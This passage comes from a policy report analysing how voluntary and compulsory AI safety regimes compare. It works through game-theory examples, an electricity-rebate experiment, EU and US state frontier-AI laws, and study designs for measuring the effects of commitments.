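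Putting invented numbers into their simplest formula shows how a minimum can backfire. Suppose each company receives 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the number of units it adds itself. Without rules, each company adds 1 unit.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
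| Finished product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| Developer's system must reach 1.2 and finished product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Setting a minimum safety level of 1.8 for the finished product makes it less safe, even though it reached 2 without the minimum. The developer can now count on the specialist to bring the product up to 1.8 whatever happens, so the developer stops spending on safety and the specialist pays for all of it. With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has this effect.

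Legal safety minimums for both companies can leave everyone better off. Each company would gain from more safety if the other paid for half, but neither can rely on the other to do so. The law gives them that assurance, much as an enforceable pledge would.

The danger Laufer and colleagues identify arises when a weak rule applies only to the specialist, so they have not shown that weak compulsory rules lower safety in general. California's law applies to the large developers, so it doesn't have this particular flaw. Their result is also purely theoretical, and a developer with a reputation to protect might not drop its safety work just because a hospital supplier had to do some.

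### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic's February 2026 change to a safety commitment closely fits the theory. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The original pledge resembled the strategy of the safe outsider, which is careful whatever its rival does. In the race model, that strategy earns 0.6 against an unsafe rival, so a company would understandably want to get out of the pledge. The new version depends on Anthropic's position in the race, whereas the mutual pledge that succeeds in the model depends on whether rivals have made the same promise. If every developer adopted the new version, at most one could have a significant lead, and nobody would pause in a close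 race, which is probably when competitors are most tempted to cut corners.

A conditional promise can still be more believable than an absolute one. Few people would expect a company to let its rivals overtake it indefinitely, and rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a promise that everyone expects the company to drop. Governments and rivals can also see from the condition what would have to change before the company would pause. A better condition would be something that rivals can do, such as accepting the same evaluators or the same limit on a type of training.

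In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Embedding evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to take without waiting for anyone else. The Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that step and agreed that pacing was needed.

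This roughly fits the ten-firm example. A firm will take a precaution by itself if it costs less than the 2 the firm gets back, and will wait for the others if it costs more. Hosting evaluators is presumably inexpensive compared with slowing down. Altman's promise shows that one company's move can prompt another's, but it covers the inexpensive step. Endorsing coordination requires very little of a company, and neither company had bound itself to a slower pace.

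Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. The ten-firm example leaves out a company's own reasons to delay, such as fear of lawsuits or of a damaging failure. These reasons make some caution possible without a pact, but they don't help much with risks that fall mainly on other people. For those risks, Meta's absence from an agreement on pacing could be enough to keep the other developers from slowing down.

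Competition law might be another obstacle, because an agreement among several large companies to hold back their products could look like the cartels that d'Aspremont and colleagues studied. Governments could solve that problem by approving the agreement. They could also provide the enforcement it would otherwise lack, so that companies would choose to join but could then be held to the rules.

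## When should some developers be assigned and others left to choose?

A government can bind some developers, exempt others and let the rest choose, but it needs a way to sort them. Ida and colleagues published a rule for this in *Econometrica* in January 2026, along with the experiment on Japanese electricity rebates.

### A rule for binding, exempting or offering a choice

Suppose a regulator can observe some traits of each firm, such as its size and the kind of models it builds, and let *x* be a set of these traits. Among firms with traits *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the share that would join a regime if they had the choice, while the rest would decline. Let *J*(*x*) be society's average net gain from having one of these joiners in the regime, and *D*(*x*) the average net gain from having one of the decliners in it. Either gain can be negative.

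Exempting the whole group gains nothing. Letting its members choose gains *pJ* per firm, because only the joiners take part. Binding them all gains

*A* = *pJ* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

For each set of traits, the regulator should pick whichever of these is largest. Choice beats exemption if *J* is positive and beats compulsion if *D* is negative. So the regulator should offer a choice when the joiners would bring a gain and the decliners a loss. Otherwise it should bind the group if *A* is positive and exempt it if *A* is negative.

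| Joiners would bring | Decliners would bring | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| A gain | A loss | Let the group choose |
| A gain | A gain | Bind everyone |
| A loss | A loss | Exempt everyone |
| A loss | A gain | Bind or exempt everyone, depending on the average |

The ten invented developers can fall in either the top or bottom row. Society loses 0.5 by including a careful developer, but gains 1 by including a middling one and 5 by including a careless one. When courts make developers pay for part of the harm they cause, the six that join bring an average gain of 2.3 and the four that decline would bring a loss, so letting developers choose is best. When customers pay a premium to the safest developers, only the four careful ones join. Including them brings a loss, while including the other six would bring a gain. The average across all ten is a gain of 1.2, so the regulator should bind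 everyone.

If the regulator could recognise the careful developers, it could exempt them and bind the other six. This would gain as much as the best voluntary outcome. Choice is useful only for differences that developers know about and the regulator can't see.

### The rebate experiment

In the summer of 2020, Ida and colleagues randomly divided 3,870 households around Osaka and Nagoya into three groups. They excluded 1,577 from a rebate programme, enrolled 1,486 in it and let 807 choose whether to join. The programme paid 100 yen (about $1) for every kilowatt-hour a household saved on afternoons in one week of August, compared with its July average. Nobody could lose money by taking part, yet only 37 per cent of the households given the choice joined.

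The researchers counted the supply costs that the cuts saved, including the cost of power plants that would no longer be needed, and subtracted 291 yen per participant for running the programme. A household that hardly changed its habits therefore cost more than it saved.

As in Yokohama, comparing the random groups gives estimates of *J* and *D*. Compared with the excluded households, the average gain was 181 yen in the group that could choose and 121 yen in the enrolled group. This implies a gain of about 486 yen for each household that joined and a loss of about 95 yen for each that would have declined. If the government had to treat every household alike, letting them choose would be best, though the 60-yen difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

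Ida and colleagues then looked for the best way to sort households by five traits: two measures of when the household used electricity, its income, how many people were at home on weekdays, and how confident it was that it could save energy. The next table shows the results from the December 2024 version of the paper.

| Policy | Excluded | Enrolled | Given the choice | Gain per household (yen) |
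|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Enrol everyone | 0% | 100% | 0% | 121 |
| Let everyone choose | 0% | 0% | 100% | 181 |
| Best sorting without choice | 47.6% | 52.4% | 0% | 186 |
| Best sorting with choice | 23.9% | 31.4% | 44.7% | 477 |

Sorting developers by traits alone did barely better than letting everyone choose. Combining sorting with choice more than doubled the gain, an improvement very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates of *J* and *D* within each group may explain this result.

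| Group under the best sorting | Gain per joiner (yen) | Gain per decliner (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | −738 | −69 |
| Enrolled | −187 | 600 |
| Given the choice | 2,203 | −742 |

In the group that the rule would let choose, the households sorted themselves very well. Its joiners make up only 17 per cent of all households but account for about four fifths of the total gain. The enrolled group is more surprising, because its reluctant households would save a good deal while its volunteers would apparently bring a small loss. A voluntary programme there would have recruited the wrong people. (The estimate for those volunteers is imprecise, and they may in fact have brought a gain.)

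The 477 yen is a prediction, because the experiment assigned households at random and not by the rule. A rule is also hard to score fairly, because a computer that searches through many ways of sorting people will find some that fit one sample only by chance. In simulations, scoring the rule on the same data used to find it overstated its advantage over enrolling everyone by 573 yen, more than its whole estimated gain. Ida and colleagues used a correction that removed nearly all of this error in the simulations.

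Their accounting also leaves out the nuisance to households, which the Yokohama study counted. If the reluctant households in the enrolled group would each pay more than 600 yen to avoid taking part, enrolling them would be a mistake. That seems unlikely, since they could ignore the programme without losing anything, but a similar omission could matter much more for a safety regime that delays products.

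### Charging firms that do not disclose

In the rebate scheme, every home had an electricity meter, but regulators often know how much harm an industry does in total without knowing how much each firm contributes. Cicala, Hémous and Olsen (2023), in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, designed a mixed scheme for this situation. A firm can prove how much it pollutes and pay a tax on that amount. If it offers no proof, it pays a default charge based on the average pollution of all the firms that offered none.

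Suppose that ten firms of equal size cause 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of harm, and that the charge is 1 per unit. An inspection that proves a firm's harm costs it 1. A firm causing *h* units will pay for the inspection if

*h* + 1 < default charge.

At the start nobody has proved anything, so all ten pay the overall average of 5.5.

| Round | Default charge | Firms that now prove their harm | Firms still without proof |
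|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5 to 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5 and 6 | 7 to 10 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 7 | 8, 9 and 10 |
| 4 | 9.0 | None | 8, 9 and 10 |

The four cleanest firms save money by proving they are clean. Once they leave the pool, the average harm of the remaining firms rises to 7.5, so two more firms gain by disclosing. Their departure raises the average again, and a seventh firm discloses. Cicala and colleagues call this process unravelling. If inspections were free, only the worst firm would have no reason to disclose, and the regulator could work out its harm anyway because all the others had disclosed. If an inspection cost 2, five firms would disclose instead of seven.

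The firm causing 7 units of harm pays 5.5 when nobody has disclosed and ends up paying 8, including the inspection. It discloses even though it ends up worse off, because staying silent would by then cost 8.5. An ordinary voluntary programme has to make joining attractive, whereas here each firm that discloses makes silence more expensive for the others.

Disclosure alone only changes who pays, since the ten firms' charges still add up to 55. Society gains because cleaner firms can undercut dirtier ones, and because a firm that pays for its own pollution saves money by reducing it. But the inspections use up real resources. Cicala and colleagues calculate that too many firms would disclose, because each ignores the higher charge it leaves for the rest. They therefore find that the government should add a fee for disclosing.

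The researchers applied the scheme to methane leaking from oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. In America, 15 per cent of well sites cause 70 per cent of the emissions. For wells drilled in 2019, a charge on output would cut lifetime emissions by about 4 per cent, while a tax on each well's actual emissions would cut them by 54 per cent. The researchers' headline figure of 80 per cent comes from an approximation that their exact calculation doesn't support. The emissions tax would be worth about $1.2 billion, against $60 million for the output charge. The researchers expect the voluntary version to achieve most of the emissions tax's benefit, because checking a well with a methane camera costs only about $1,000.

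The scheme works less well when firms can escape the default charge. Cicala and colleagues simulated a tariff that rich countries might put on Brazilian steel, and compared it with a case where Brazilian producers paid nothing for their emissions. A uniform tariff gained $714 million. Letting steelmakers prove they were cleaner reduced the gain to $692 million, because the dirtiest plants could avoid the tariff by selling in Brazil. Adding a well-chosen certification fee raised the gain to $866 million. The European Union's carbon charge on imports resembles this design, with a default based on average emissions plus a markup.

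An AI regulator would have trouble calculating a default charge, because nobody knows the total risk from frontier models, let alone the average among developers that disclose nothing. It could instead set one by judgement, for example by presuming that a developer without independent tests has weak safeguards, and inspecting it more often or requiring it to carry more insurance. Developers with strong safeguards would then volunteer for testing, as long as proving their safeguards worked cost less than the extra inspections. But if the tests were poor, developers would learn to pass them without becoming safer, and the regulator would scrutinise the wrong companies less.

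### Compulsory duties and an optional code in Europe

The EU's AI Act, which combines compulsory duties with an optional code of practice, is the largest mixed scheme for AI. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

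The duties behind the safety chapter apply only to the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, and estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have models above it. Ten of the code's twelve commitments are in that chapter. Providers below the threshold may sign it too, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

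| Response to the code | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others |

These are the signatories on the Commission's list in September 2026. The list had shrunk slightly from August 2025, when Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* counted 26 companies. Meta openly refused to sign, claiming that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It is still subject to the Act. xAI likewise must show by other means that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright.

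A company that signs the code gets simpler paperwork and more certainty about what the regulator wants. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The prospect of a smaller fine puts some pressure on a company that would rather stay out. The US government went too far, though, when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, since Meta refused.

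The value of that inducement depends on enforcement. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine model providers until August 2026. A company that refused to sign therefore risked little in the first year. The advantage of signing will become clear only once the Commission has dealt with similar failings by signatories and non-signatories.

The rule from the rebate experiment supports this kind of choice only if the Commission examines the alternatives at least as closely as it examines compliance with the code. A provider that declines the code may have a better or cheaper way to meet the same duty, in which case forcing it to use the code would cause a loss. But it may also have declined because its safeguards are weak and the alternative is harder for officials to check. Without close examination, the option will attract providers with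 weak safeguards. Meta's refusal alone doesn't show which reason applies to it.

### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed compulsory laws for frontier developers, and California has added an optional scheme for independent assessments.

| Law | Who is bound | What is optional | What joining earns, or the penalty for breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, but mostly large ones | Much of what the safety framework promises | Up to $1 million per violation |
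| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, but mostly large ones | Possibly, reporting incidents under federal rules instead | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, but mostly large ones | Disclosing more than the minimum | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| California's SB 813 | No developer | An assessment by a verifier the state has approved | Evidence for use in a lawsuit |

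SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required safety frameworks since January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

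Even those companies largely decide what goes into the safety framework that SB 53 requires them to publish. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a company can then be fined for failing to follow its own framework. This makes its voluntary promises binding, like the enforceable pledge in the race model. It also gives the company a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

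New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment defines large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by computing power. It also reduced the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models* describes a new state office that will be able to approve federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents.

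From January 2028, Illinois's frontier AI law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow its framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. Developers will also have to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting problems. The law encourages developers to match the industry's best practice on disclosure but doesn't require it, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

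A revenue threshold is a crude way to sort companies because revenue is only loosely related to the harm a company could prevent. A start-up with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue would be exempt from most of SB 53. In the ten-developer example, if only the four careful developers and two of the middling ones had enough revenue to be covered, the law would have a net gain of zero. The usual reason for exempting smaller companies is that compliance costs them more relative to their size. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the harm those companies could prevent.

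Politics also affected which developers legislators chose to cover. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped compulsory audits in response to opposition. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes each year, but the legislature can ignore them.

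The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A developer that expected to lose more than that by reporting an incident or following its framework might risk the fine, although it would also have to consider its reputation and the possibility of several violations at once.

### What California offers for an audit

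SB 813, which California's governor signed in September 2026, has no threshold because it doesn't compel developers to do anything. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The law states that developers need not hire one. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

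The original offer was much more generous. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes it, a developer would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm from any system that a private body had certified. This kind of inducement is called a safe harbour.

Immunity would probably have attracted far more developers, including some that expected to cause a lot of harm. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $50 million, and certification costs $5 million. Getting certified would save it $45 million, even if certification required only minor changes. The threat of lawsuits would also no longer give it a reason to do more than the certifier required. Whether society gained would depend almost entirely on how strict the certifier was.

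The enacted version avoids that danger but may attract few developers. An audit that reduced the same developer's expected legal costs by a tenth would be worth $5 million, which only just covers its price. An audit could also hurt the developer in court if it found problems that the developer failed to fix. Developers that expect a good report are therefore the most likely to volunteer, which is selection on levels.

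Developers will also be able to choose their own verifier. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but a developer can still switch verifiers after a harsh report, as the plants in Gujarat could switch auditors.

### Could a regulator of a dozen developers know enough?

The rebate experiment needed thousands of households. The estimated gain of 2,203 yen per joiner in the group given the choice had a margin of error of 857 yen either way. If developers varied as much as the households did, an experiment with 12 of them would have a margin about 18 times as wide, or about 15,400 yen, and the regulator couldn't tell whether the joiners brought a gain or a loss.

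A regulator that oversees only a few companies can find out far more about each one. It can read their incident reports, question their staff and test their models, so it needs to guess less from traits such as revenue. But if it exempts developers that look careful, every developer has a reason to look careful during the assessment. The rule also adds up participants' gains as if they were independent, which is reasonable for households saving electricity but not for competing developers.

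Fortunately, the rule often needs only a rough idea of whether a gain is positive, and the costs of the possible mistakes may be very unequal. In the ten-developer example, binding a careful developer wastes 0.5, while exempting a careless one forgoes 5. If *q* is the chance that a particular developer is careless, and it would otherwise be careful, binding it is worthwhile when

5*q* > 0.5(1 − *q*),

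or when *q* is above about 9 per cent. The regulator wouldn't need to be at all sure that the developer was careless. With a compliance cost of 3 instead of 1, the required chance would be about 45 per cent, so the case for binding everyone is much better for cheap duties than for expensive ones.

This suggests sorting the duties as well as the developers. Reporting a serious incident is a small burden, and a developer that would decline to report is quite likely to be one whose incidents matter. Reporting therefore seems to belong in the row where decliners would bring a gain, and all three state laws are right to make it compulsory for the companies they cover. The choice of testing method is different because a developer may decline a standard test when it has a better one, and the regulator can learn something by letting it try.

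Independent audits are the harder case, because they cost more and their quality is uncertain. Some of the developers with the most serious problems would probably decline an audit, which favours requiring audits, as Illinois does for large developers. A large developer that pays for an audit in Illinois might be able to use it in California as well, since SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplicate assessments where it can. California's optional scheme could then matter most to companies too small for Illinois to compel, such as a start-up that wants to convince its first big customers that its model is safe.

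## How can the effect of a commitment be measured when its signatories chose themselves?

Ida and colleagues could estimate how a rebate would affect reluctant households because a lottery had enrolled some of them anyway. No government has assigned an AI safety commitment by lottery, and no study appears to have estimated the causal effect of any AI commitment. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that early White House signatories scored higher and attributed this to practices that already matched the commitments. They also note that there is little evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of voluntary and mandatory AI policy.

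### The gap between volunteers and everyone else

The economist List (2026), in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, gives a formula for the error that comes from studying only volunteers. Let *β* be the amount by which a regime would improve a particular developer's conduct, and let *P* be 1 if that developer joins and 0 if it doesn't. Then

E(*β* | *P* = 1) − E(*β*) = Cov(*P*, *β*) / E(*P*).

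The left side is the effect on joiners minus the average effect. On the right, E(*P*) is take-up. Cov(*P*, *β*) is the covariance of joining with gains, which is positive if the developers that would improve most tend to join, negative if they tend to stay out, and zero if the two are unrelated. Because it is divided by take-up, the same covariance produces a larger difference when few developers join.

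Among the ten invented developers, the average effect is 2.2. When only the four careful ones join, the covariance is −0.68 and take-up is 0.4, so the effect on joiners is 1.7 below the average. When the other six join instead, the covariance is +0.68 and take-up is 0.6, so the effect on joiners is about 1.1 above it.

Comparing signatories with outsiders also includes any head start the signatories had. The 5.2-unit gap between the four careful developers and the rest is the average effect of 2.2, minus 1.7 because the commitment affects those four less than the average developer, plus 4.7 for their head start.

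Nobody can observe the covariance directly, because nobody knows how much the absentees would have gained. List therefore works out the error under assumptions. He supposes that gains and the inclination to join both follow a bell curve, with a correlation *ρ* between them. If *σ* is the standard deviation of gains and *m* their mean, the error as a share of the average effect is

*ρ* × (*σ*/*m*) × *λ*.

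Here *λ* is the number of standard deviations by which the joiners' average inclination to join exceeds everyone's, so it rises as take-up falls. List sets the correlation at a modest 0.3 and assumes that the standard deviation of gains equals their mean. If half join, *λ* is 0.80 and the overstatement is 0.3 × 1 × 0.80, or 24 per cent. If a tenth join, the overstatement is 53 per cent. The next table applies this to a regime whose true average effect is 10. Its last column reverses the sign of the correlation, which List doesn't do.

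| Share who join | *λ* | Effect on joiners if *ρ* = 0.3 | Effect on joiners if *ρ* = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 17.3 | 2.7 |

These sizes are believable. About a quarter of Medicare's hospitals stayed in its payment programme, and using them to predict the average effect would have overstated it by 11 per cent for total claims and 70 per cent for nursing-facility claims. List's figure for the overstatement at that level of take-up is 38 per cent, which is between the two. For AI commitments, it is uncertain even whether using the signatories would overstate or understate the average effect.

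The error also depends on how much people know when they decide. List contrasts clinical trials, which must tell patients about the likely benefits and risks, with laboratory experiments that advertise only "a decision-making study" and a fee. People who answer the advertisement don't know what the experiment is, so they can't select themselves by how much they would gain. Developers are more like the patients, because their lawyers will have read every clause of a safety commitment.

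### When volunteers are the right sample

Sometimes a government wants to know the effect on joiners. List points out that if a policy will be opt-in, with similar information and costs of joining, volunteers are the right sample. A trial of voluntary audits could be a good guide to the effects of California's SB 813, which leaves audits optional, but a poor guide to those of Illinois's law, which will require them. Even for SB 813, the trial could mislead if its audits were free and developers later had to pay, since some would volunteer only for free audits.

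Randomising within a voluntary pilot measures the effect only on developers that volunteer. Suppose a government invites 12 developers to try a new kind of audit, six agree, and a lottery picks three of those six to go first. The lottery gives neither group of three a systematic advantage, so any difference between them, beyond chance, is the effect of the audit. But the comparison leaves out the six that declined. If the audit raises volunteers' safety scores by 10 points and would raise the others' by 2, the average effect across all 12 is 6, and the pilot's estimate will tend to be about 10. Repeating the pilot with more volunteers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this gap.

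List doesn't object to estimating the 10-point effect on participants, which is real, but he objects when researchers apply it to everyone. He wants them to compare their volunteers with everyone they invited, and to show how their conclusion changes with different assumptions about the rest. In the pilot, if the effect on the six decliners could be anything from 0 to 20 points, the average effect across all invitees is between 5 and 15. For AI commitments, outsiders usually can't compare signatories with invitees because they don't know who was invited. A government could fix that by publishing its invitation list.

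### Learning from what participants give up

*Selective trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) proposed an experiment that uses people's willingness to take part. It is meant for treatments whose results depend on effort that researchers can't see. A new seed may do badly in an ordinary trial because it is bad, or because farmers who doubted it planted it in their worst soil. In a selective trial, participants can give up something, such as money or time, for a better chance of getting the treatment. A lottery still decides who gets it, so there are treated and untreated people at each level of willingness.

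Suppose 40 software companies enter a trial of free safety testing. A company that contributes a week of staff time has an 80 per cent chance of being tested, and any other company has a 20 per cent chance. Half of the companies contribute.

| Company | Number tested | Number not tested | Flaws fixed if tested | Flaws fixed if not | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed a week | 16 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
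| Did not contribute | 4 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Comparing all the tested companies with all the untested ones would overstate the effect, at 4.6 extra flaws fixed per company, because most of the tested companies were keen and would have fixed more flaws anyway. Comparing within each row gives an effect of 4 for the keen companies and 1 for the others. A regulator deciding whether to make the scheme optional needs to know both that a compulsory scheme would lead to about 2.5 extra fixes per company and that an optional one that attracted only keen companies would lead to 4 per joiner.

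The 40 companies had to agree to enter the trial, so its results may not apply to companies that would refuse to enter. Keen companies may also work harder to fix the flaws that a test uncovers, in which case some of their larger effect comes from that extra effort. A company might also give up a week of staff time for the publicity. In a trial of 12 frontier developers instead of 40 companies, one or two unusual developers could determine the result.

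### Records made before anyone signs

A record of what companies did before signing would take little effort to compile and would improve most of the other study designs. Some of the material already exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now commonly publish the results of their pre-release tests in documents called model cards or system cards. A researcher could use the same method to score the cards published before and after a commitment.

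The usual way to estimate the effect of signing is to subtract the change in non-signatories' scores from the change in signatories' scores, since laws, customers and the models themselves also change over the same period. If signatories rise from 40 points to 70 and non-signatories from 30 to 50, the estimate is 30 − 20, or 10 points. This is the effect on the companies that signed, and it is right only if they would otherwise have improved as fast as non-signatories did. Companies that were already improving quickly may be the ones that sign.

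Companies may change their behavior in anticipation of signing, which could distort the baseline. They negotiate commitments for weeks or months and sometimes draft them, so a developer may hire its safety team before the signing ceremony. A baseline recorded on the day of signing would then miss part of the effect. A company could also hold back an improvement to announce it at the ceremony, which would exaggerate the effect. The record should therefore begin before companies are invited to sign.

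A commitment may also change the behaviour of companies that don't sign it. Most Chinese companies did not join the Seoul commitments in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the organisers had approached them and that their absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. Some later made similar promises. If they did so because of the Seoul commitments, subtracting their improvement from that of the signatories would understate the commitments' effect.

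The best evidence that a commitment changed anything probably comes from timing. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous. Wildeford lists five signatories that published frameworks around the next summit, in Paris in February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. Five companies are unlikely to have chosen the same few weeks by coincidence. The Seoul promise, or the prospect of embarrassment in Paris, very likely affected when they published and perhaps whether they did, though publishing a framework doesn't show that a company changed its conduct. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight of the signatories, who by then numbered 20, had not published a framework.

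Framework texts are easier to track than conduct. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects 43 versions of frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after Seoul. Across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. For 64 per cent of the important changes, readers could not have learned both the change and its direction from the developer's own account of the revision. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a general mention counts as disclosure.

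Zhu's 75 per cent may be somewhat high, because he counted a change that went in both directions as a weakening. A language model did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked the results by hand. Still, his archive shows that a company may no longer be under the commitment it originally made, which is a problem for any before-and-after study. If a company's conduct gets worse after two years, the commitment may have failed, or the company may have loosened it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that some revisions may change what a company discloses but not its internal practice.

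### Early and late joiners

Companies that sign later are a better comparison group than companies that never sign, because they were also willing to sign. The difference between how much early and later signers improve, while only the early signers are under the commitment, is an estimate of its effect on the early signers.

The White House commitments are poorly suited to comparing early joiners with later ones. The first two rounds were only two months apart, and the order of invitation was far from random. Apple joined ten months after the second round, but it is a single company. A company that expects to join soon may also start preparing before it signs, which would make the effect of joining look smaller than it is.

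Comparing late signatories with early ones can give a badly wrong estimate of a commitment's effect once every company has joined. Suppose a commitment raises a company's score by 5 points a year once it signs, and one group signs in 2024 and another in 2025. Both groups improve by 5 points during 2025, so a researcher who compared the late group with the early one would conclude that signing had no effect. The researcher needs to compare the late group with companies that have not signed yet.

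A researcher who started now to record what Google, Meta and other non-signatories of the Paris Call are doing would have a proper baseline if any of them later signed.

### Drawing lots for audits

A regulator that can't audit every developer at once could choose the order by lottery. The difference between the developers already audited and those still waiting would then estimate the audit's effect. If the law requires audits, as Illinois's will for large developers, the estimate applies to every company the law covers, willing or not, whereas under a voluntary accord it applies only to signatories.

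With six companies, as in the White House accord, there are only 20 ways to choose which three are audited first. Even if all three audited companies did better than all three that were waiting, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Zhu had the same problem when he compared two ways of announcing revisions across eight pairs of framework versions. The pairs could be divided in 56 ways, and he could not distinguish a difference of eight percentage points from chance.

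If a lottery picked six of 12 developers for early audits, there would be 924 possible draws, but a study could still reliably detect only a large effect. The White House signatories' scores had a standard deviation of 19.5 points. If the 12 developers' scores varied that much, the audits would have to raise scores by about 35 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If scores from before the audits predicted three quarters of the variation in later scores, an effect of about 18 points would be enough. The inspections in California reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent, and it took 409 pairs of workplaces to show it.

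With only a few companies to study, auditors could get more data by choosing at random which duties to examine at each one. A developer might have ten duties under a law, such as guarding model weights or protecting whistleblowers, and an auditor could examine a random five this year and the rest next year. Twelve developers would then provide 120 cases. But a company that knows which duties will be examined may move staff to them from the others, making the audit look more effective than it is. Keeping the selection secret until the auditor arrives would prevent this, although the company would then prepare for all ten, and the study would miss the effect of that preparation.

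### Drawing lots for inducements

The Yokohama experiment randomised a $60 payment for joining, and List recommends the same approach for studies that rely on volunteers. He cites a survey of labour market conditions in which researchers randomised the incentives for answering. They found a large difference between people who took part and people who didn't. This difference was not visible in the survey's own data, and standard corrections handled it badly.

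A government could try this with the many smaller companies that build on frontier models. It could invite 1,000 of them to adopt a safety code and offer to waive the registration fee for a randomly chosen half. As in Yokohama, comparing the two halves would give the effect on companies that joined only because of the inducement, not on those that would join without it or refuse even with it. The comparison works only if the inducement affects safety solely by getting companies to join. A fee waiver probably meets that condition. Free testing would not, because it could make a company safer whether or not it joined.

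An inducement to sign might change the decision of only one frontier developer, or none. A government would also struggle to justify choosing at random to offer Google better terms than Microsoft.

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, data and applications, has enough users for a randomised trial. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million of the pages on which owners describe what they have uploaded. Only 1,394 (0.033 per cent) referred to the EU's AI Act in a relevant way, and most of those mentions were brief statements about compliance or who was responsible for it. The researchers suggest that the site provide templates and automatic checks. If it introduced these for a random selection of owners first, it could learn quickly whether they improve documentation. However, the trial would measure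 only documentation, and mostly among developers whose models are far from the frontier.

### Just above and just below a legal threshold

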